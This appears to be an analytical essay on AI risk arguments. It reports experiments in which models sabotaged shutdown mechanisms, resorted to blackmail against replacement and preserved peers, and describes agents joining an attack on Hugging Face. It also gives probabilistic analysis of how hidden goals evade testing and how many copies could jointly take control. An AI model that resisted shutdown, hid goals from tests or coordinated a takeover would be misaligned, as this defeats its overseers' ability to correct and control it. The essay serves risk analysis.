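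*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) comes closest. The researchers let models trade credits against the discontinuation of a counterparty, either a copy of the model or something else. GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, acted as though it placed some value on keeping the counterparty going, whatever it was. GLM did so at similar rates whether or not its actions were public, which suggests that it wasn't cooperating in order to be treated well in return. The researchers reached a similar conclusion about Claude Fable 5.1 in most cases. These results make it less likely that current models cooperate for the reason given in the two-copy example, where each copy helps because it expects the other to make the same choice.

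In one setting, and only under explicit instructions, Fable valued credits won by its own copies more than credits won by others. This preference falls short of a shared goal, since a person can favor relatives and still compete with them for an inheritance. Fable also became more willing to let its copies be discontinued in exchange for credits, and it extended this to a different model with similar goals. In that setting, Fable's choices seemed to depend on the other system's goals as well as its weights.

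## Which risk arguments depend on which property

Whether copies share a goal matters a lot for some dangers and hardly at all for others. A thousand purchasing agents with a common goal might conspire, but a single agent could empty the firm's bank account alone. The other three properties also matter much more for some dangers than for others, so a finding about one property bears only on the arguments that use it. Five arguments cover much of the debate about risk from advanced AI.

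### Five arguments and their premises

The oldest of the five predicts that an agent will seek resources because they serve almost any goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would help an agent that wants to cure cancer, and equally one that wants to make paperclips. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a goal that more resources would serve.
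2. It notices this and is able to get them.
3. Nothing else it cares about, and no rule it follows, outweighs the gain.
4. It would seek enough resources, by harmful enough means, to cause a disaster.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) complains that people often defend the first premise and assume the rest. He says money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that a catastrophe for humanity would frustrate many final goals. The argument therefore has to assume that the agent places no final value on things like human welfare, or that its other goals can outweigh them. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Gallow has argued that an agent with randomly selected desires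 would be biased toward such choices but not guaranteed to make them.

These objections weaken the third and fourth premises without refuting them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused and gave good moral reasons. But what a model says it would do is weak evidence of what it will do, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why it is wrong to break into a company's computers.

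Another argument is that a system might behave well until it can safely act on a hidden goal. This requires a goal that concerns what happens later and that the system's developers would remove if they knew about it. The system must understand why it should hide the goal, be able to behave well in the meantime, recognize a safe opportunity, and still have the goal when the opportunity comes.

Many copies might also take control together. This assumes that the copies could jointly do what none could do alone, that enough of them would act at about the same time, that each would have some reason to take part, and that neither people nor dissenting copies could stop them. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a scenario where the joint capability is easy to imagine, because 200,000 copies of a future model form a kind of virtual corporation inside an AI company and manage some of its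 security software.

The argument about accidents doesn't require the AI to have an unwanted goal. Its premises are that people put an erratic system in charge of something dangerous, that they can't predict its failures well enough to prevent them all, and that one failure can do great damage. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* quotes an example from Anthropic's blog post about the hot mess experiments, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

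Finally, many instances might misbehave alike in similar situations without having a lasting goal. They would need to share a disposition that a certain kind of situation triggers, many of them would have to meet that situation at once, and the combined effect would have to exceed what safeguards against isolated failures can handle. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports that adding another AI system to the context of a shutdown decision raised the rate at which GPT-4o acted to preserve itself from 1 to 43 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 2 to 83 percent. If thousands of instances encountered a change like this in their context at the same time, their behavior would shift in the same way.

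### How the properties bear on each argument

Each entry below compares two systems that have the same abilities and the same goals or dispositions, but only one has the property. "Greater" and "smaller" describe how the property changes the risk.

| Argument | Behavioral consistency | Transitivity and completeness | Goal stability | Cross-instance unity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent seeks resources | Greater | Greater | Greater | Irrelevant |
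| A system hides its goal until it can act safely | Greater | Greater | Required | Greater |
| Many copies take control together | Greater | Greater | Greater | Greater |
| Erratic systems cause accidents | Smaller | Irrelevant | Smaller | Smaller |
| Many instances misbehave alike | Required to some degree | Irrelevant | Greater or smaller | Greater |

A hidden goal is dangerous only if it lasts until the system can act on it. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* accepts that hiding a goal in this way requires a system that strongly resists changes to the goal, but doubts that capable systems will be like that. It argues that people and other animals have values that vary with context rather than fixed final goals. A commenter replied that agents with changeable values could still build a successor with a fixed goal. That is a reason to worry about the successor, but it doesn't show that the first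 system would hide anything.

A system could also look deceptive without planning to deceive. Kokotajlo describes "if-else" goals, where an AI pursues one goal in most circumstances and another when some condition holds. He and two colleagues gave probabilities of 80, 90 and 80 percent that such switching would feature prominently in the behavior of the model in their scenario. If the condition never arose in testing, the system would pass every test and then misbehave in use. But it wouldn't have passed the tests as part of a plan to misbehave later, so this case belongs with those where instances misbehave in the same way.

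*Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that instrumental convergence also needs rethinking if systems lack fixed final goals. However, money remains as useful as before to an agent that drifts from minimizing cost to maximizing speed. The agent may waste some of what it gathered for the old goal, so stable goals increase the risk from resource-seeking, but the risk doesn't depend on them.

The entries for transitivity and completeness are also open to dispute. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume a unified optimizer with one overriding goal, whereas humans have no single utility function and have to make trade-offs. But a utility function can represent trade-offs, like the hospital administrator's between money and lives, and an agent with complete and transitive preferences may care about many things. Caring about the people it might harm would restrain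 it more than cycles or gaps in its preferences would. A cycle among three suppliers would cost the agent some fees, but it would still want a bigger budget just as much. A gap could remove a motive, as in Thornley's shutdown proposal, but only if it were in the right place.

Behavioral consistency helps a system hide a goal because the system has to pass many tests without revealing it. A system that gave itself away once in a thousand tests on average would have about a 0.7 percent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 5,000 independent tests undetected. Consistency isn't strictly required, since developers could mistake a revealing slip for an ordinary error, especially if the system makes many errors. For an agent that seeks resources openly, consistency matters mainly because a plan with many steps is more likely to work if chance details of wording don't divert the agent from it.

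Copies of an AI system could take control together without sharing a goal. Rivals can all benefit from removing whoever controls them, and can fight over the results later. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, although most were trying to pass their own tests. A shared goal would make such a group more dangerous, because its members would have less to bargain over and less reason to betray one another.

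Goal stability and unity usually help prevent accidents, since an operator that stays focused on the plant and doesn't work against its colleagues will cause fewer of them. Circular preferences matter little, because engineers can observe a controller that repeats the same cycle every time. Sohl-Dickstein adds that erratic failures would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent system with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with human interests. This reassurance applies only to frequent failures. If a failure happens once in a million runs, ten thousand test runs have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing it, but it would occur about once a day in a service with a million daily runs.

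The same trigger can make many instances misbehave alike only if their responses are somewhat consistent. That consistency can be modest, since a trigger that affects one instance in five would still set off 200 out of 1,000. Goal stability could increase or reduce this risk. An agent firmly committed to a harmless task might ignore an invitation to join an attack, but in July many agents joined one because they wouldn't give up on tests they couldn't pass honestly.

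### A different goal in every session

An AI might seek power in every session even if its goal were different each time. This argument appears in the discussion of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team examined a test by Palisade Research in which a model works through math problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will trigger its shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. The team concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning that the model was trying to finish what it saw as its main task. When the prompt stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

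One of the investigators said the test showed only "narrow" instrumental convergence, where a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the assigned task. The investigator was more worried about a goal that a model would carry from one context to another. A commenter replied that this difference wasn't central to the risk. Even if a model received a new utility function every time it started, the commenter argued, nearly all of these functions would be easier to satisfy with more resources and without interruption. Each instance would therefore work out again that power is useful and seek it, without needing a continuing goal or a sense of identity.

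Power-seeking can recur without a lasting goal, but the harm depends on what carries over from one session to the next. If nothing does, including memory, money, passwords and allies, a thousand sessions could each take over one account without any agent ever controlling a thousand accounts. Any takeover would have to succeed within a single session, starting from whatever access the owner had provided. One session could still do serious damage, for example by destroying a hospital's records, and longer sessions would allow more. Instances running at the same time could also find each other and cooperate, although their different goals would give them reasons to compete for the same computers.

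In practice, some access or resources usually carry over from one instance to the next. A stolen password works for anyone who finds it, and a program left on a server can keep running after the session ends. An instance has little reason to save resources for a successor with a different goal, but also little reason to clean up after itself. The next instance may find the password in a shared file and use it for its own purposes. Power could therefore accumulate in files and accounts even as goals changed between instances. To prevent this, developers would have to revoke access and reset machines between sessions as well as erase the model's memory.

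Another reason the investigator cared whether goals come from the prompt is that, if they do, developers can add a rule that overrides the task, such as never doing anything the model's creators would disapprove of if fully informed. The commenter guessed that a general rule wouldn't have stopped the sabotage and that the prompt had to mention shutdown explicitly. The investigator agreed about this case but blamed the strange setup, since the models sometimes interpreted the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle.

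*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* gives a further reason for caution. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sabotaged shutdown to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how clear and strong the instruction to allow shutdown was. They were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message, although developers would normally put an overriding rule in the system prompt.

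### Relative and absolute coherence

In a discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter proposed separate names for two meanings of coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts fit together, compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is how much the system can bring together for a task. Someone who memorizes theorems without connecting them to the rest of the mathematics they know can solve more problems, but has lower relative coherence. The commenter also thought that Google was probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more.

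On this view, an argument for AI risk requires only absolute coherence. The commenter imagined a young civilization of orcas, which would be much safer living next to a nematode than next to humans, however well organized the nematode was. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* made a similar point about amoebas, which people often kill by the million without noticing when they pour bleach down a drain. That commenter argued that disorder would protect the weaker party only if it grew fast enough to offset the stronger party's growing power, and that Sohl-Dickstein hadn't shown that it does.

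These examples show that a disorganized agent can harm a much weaker one. They are weaker evidence about a conflict with people, who can notice an attack and respond in ways that amoebas can't. To take control despite such opposition, an AI system might need many instances to succeed at once, and disunity among them could greatly reduce what it achieves.

Suppose a plan needs ten instances to act on a goal, and each does so with probability 0.9. If they act independently, the probability that all ten act is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If they all act or all refrain together, it is 0.9. On average, nine instances act in both cases, so independence wouldn't reduce the expected harm if each instance did separate damage. But when the plan needs all ten, independence cuts its chance of success by more than half. The reduction is larger when each instance is less likely to act. If that probability is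 0.1, the plan succeeds one time in ten billion when the instances act independently and one time in ten when they act together.

The protection depends on the plan's having no spare instances:

| Situation | Success if instances vary independently | Success if they act or refrain together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten instances, all needed | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Thirteen instances, any ten sufficient | 0.97 | 0.90 |
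| Thirteen instances, and any that refrains exposes the plan | 0.25 | 0.90 |

With three spare instances, independent variation makes success more likely, because a few refusals no longer stop the plan. Disunity protects people much better if the instances that refuse also raise the alarm. Developers therefore have a reason to train models to report such plans as well as refuse to join them.

Disunity can also keep a system from noticing opportunities. Kokotajlo describes someone who serves an activist group's goals among activists and an employer's goals at work, and never thinks about one while doing the other. This person misses easy ways to help the group through the job, or the employer through the group. An AI with separate goals in separate contexts might likewise not notice that access it gained for one task could serve another.

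Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a company's internal rules may let it direct many people toward a more coherent goal than they would pursue alone. Software can do the same for AI instances by assigning tasks, passing on messages and replacing instances that fail. Developers are already building such software because it makes groups of agents more useful. Low relative coherence is therefore an obstacle to plans with many necessary parts, but ordinary product development may reduce it.

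### Three inferences that need another premise

Confusing these properties does the most harm when someone measures one and draws a conclusion about another. For example, a model that gives different answers on different runs may seem too disorganized to have a dangerous goal. Sohl-Dickstein concluded from his survey that people should worry less about existential risk from errors in value alignment. Inferring from inconsistent answers that a system has no dangerous goal requires assuming that its goals vary whenever its answers do. This could be true of a model that picked up its aims from accidents of sampling. But a goal can also stay the same while behavior varies. A buyer can waver between options while always trying to keep costs down, and a burglar can give the police three different alibis while always trying to avoid arrest.

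RobertM disputed this step when Hägele and colleagues drew conclusions about future AI from their error-incoherence results. A co-author agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Researchers could test the missing premise by giving many instances an opportunity to pursue unwanted goals and checking whether they pursue the same one. The risks from accidents and from power-seeking within a session would remain even if every instance had a different goal.

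Others infer from a model's transitive choices that it pursues a goal. Those choices show only how the model ranks the options it is offered. The inference also assumes that the ranking concerns outcomes in the world, and that the model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly when nobody is asking it to choose. Kokotajlo distinguishes goals, which concern consequences, from principles, which concern other features of an action, such as whether it breaks a promise. He says the expected-utility model encourages people to imagine agents that pursue long-term goals without principles. A purchasing agent could rank honest offers over evasive ones, and evasive offers over false ones, without any plan to make the world more honest.

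Shah disputed the inference, arguing that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Thorstad notes that many arguments that artificial agents will seek power assume that these agents have and optimize goals, and he cites the philosopher Adam Bales's view that this may not be obvious. Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't write better essays for outcomes they preferred, which is evidence against the added premise, at least with respect to effort.

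Completing long tasks also does not by itself show that a system has a goal it will protect. That inference assumes that the goal outlasts the task, or at least that the system would put it ahead of an instruction to stop. The DeepMind team's results are evidence against this assumption for the models it tested. When the prompt asked them to shut down only after finishing the math problems, they complied every time. If they had cared about solving math problems in general, or about continuing to run, they would have had a reason to resist then too.

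Another LessWrong commenter said that models don't try to get more tasks, as they might if they valued completing tasks for its own sake. A researcher disagreed, saying that the results of experiments with o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made sense only if the models had preferences about what happens beyond the current episode.

Some evidence also suggests that models protect themselves even without a long task to finish. A commenter on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* cited an experiment in which Anthropic gave models no explicit goal and told them that a replacement system would share their goals. Most still resorted to blackmail to prevent the replacement. Anthropic's researchers suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the setup. The length of the tasks a model can finish wouldn't have predicted the blackmail,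 whatever its cause.

The commenter who proposed the different-goal argument expects training on longer tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning. Researchers could test this by giving successive models a chance to avoid shutdown after finishing their work. If models with longer time horizons took that chance more often, completing long tasks would become better evidence that a model has a goal it would protect.
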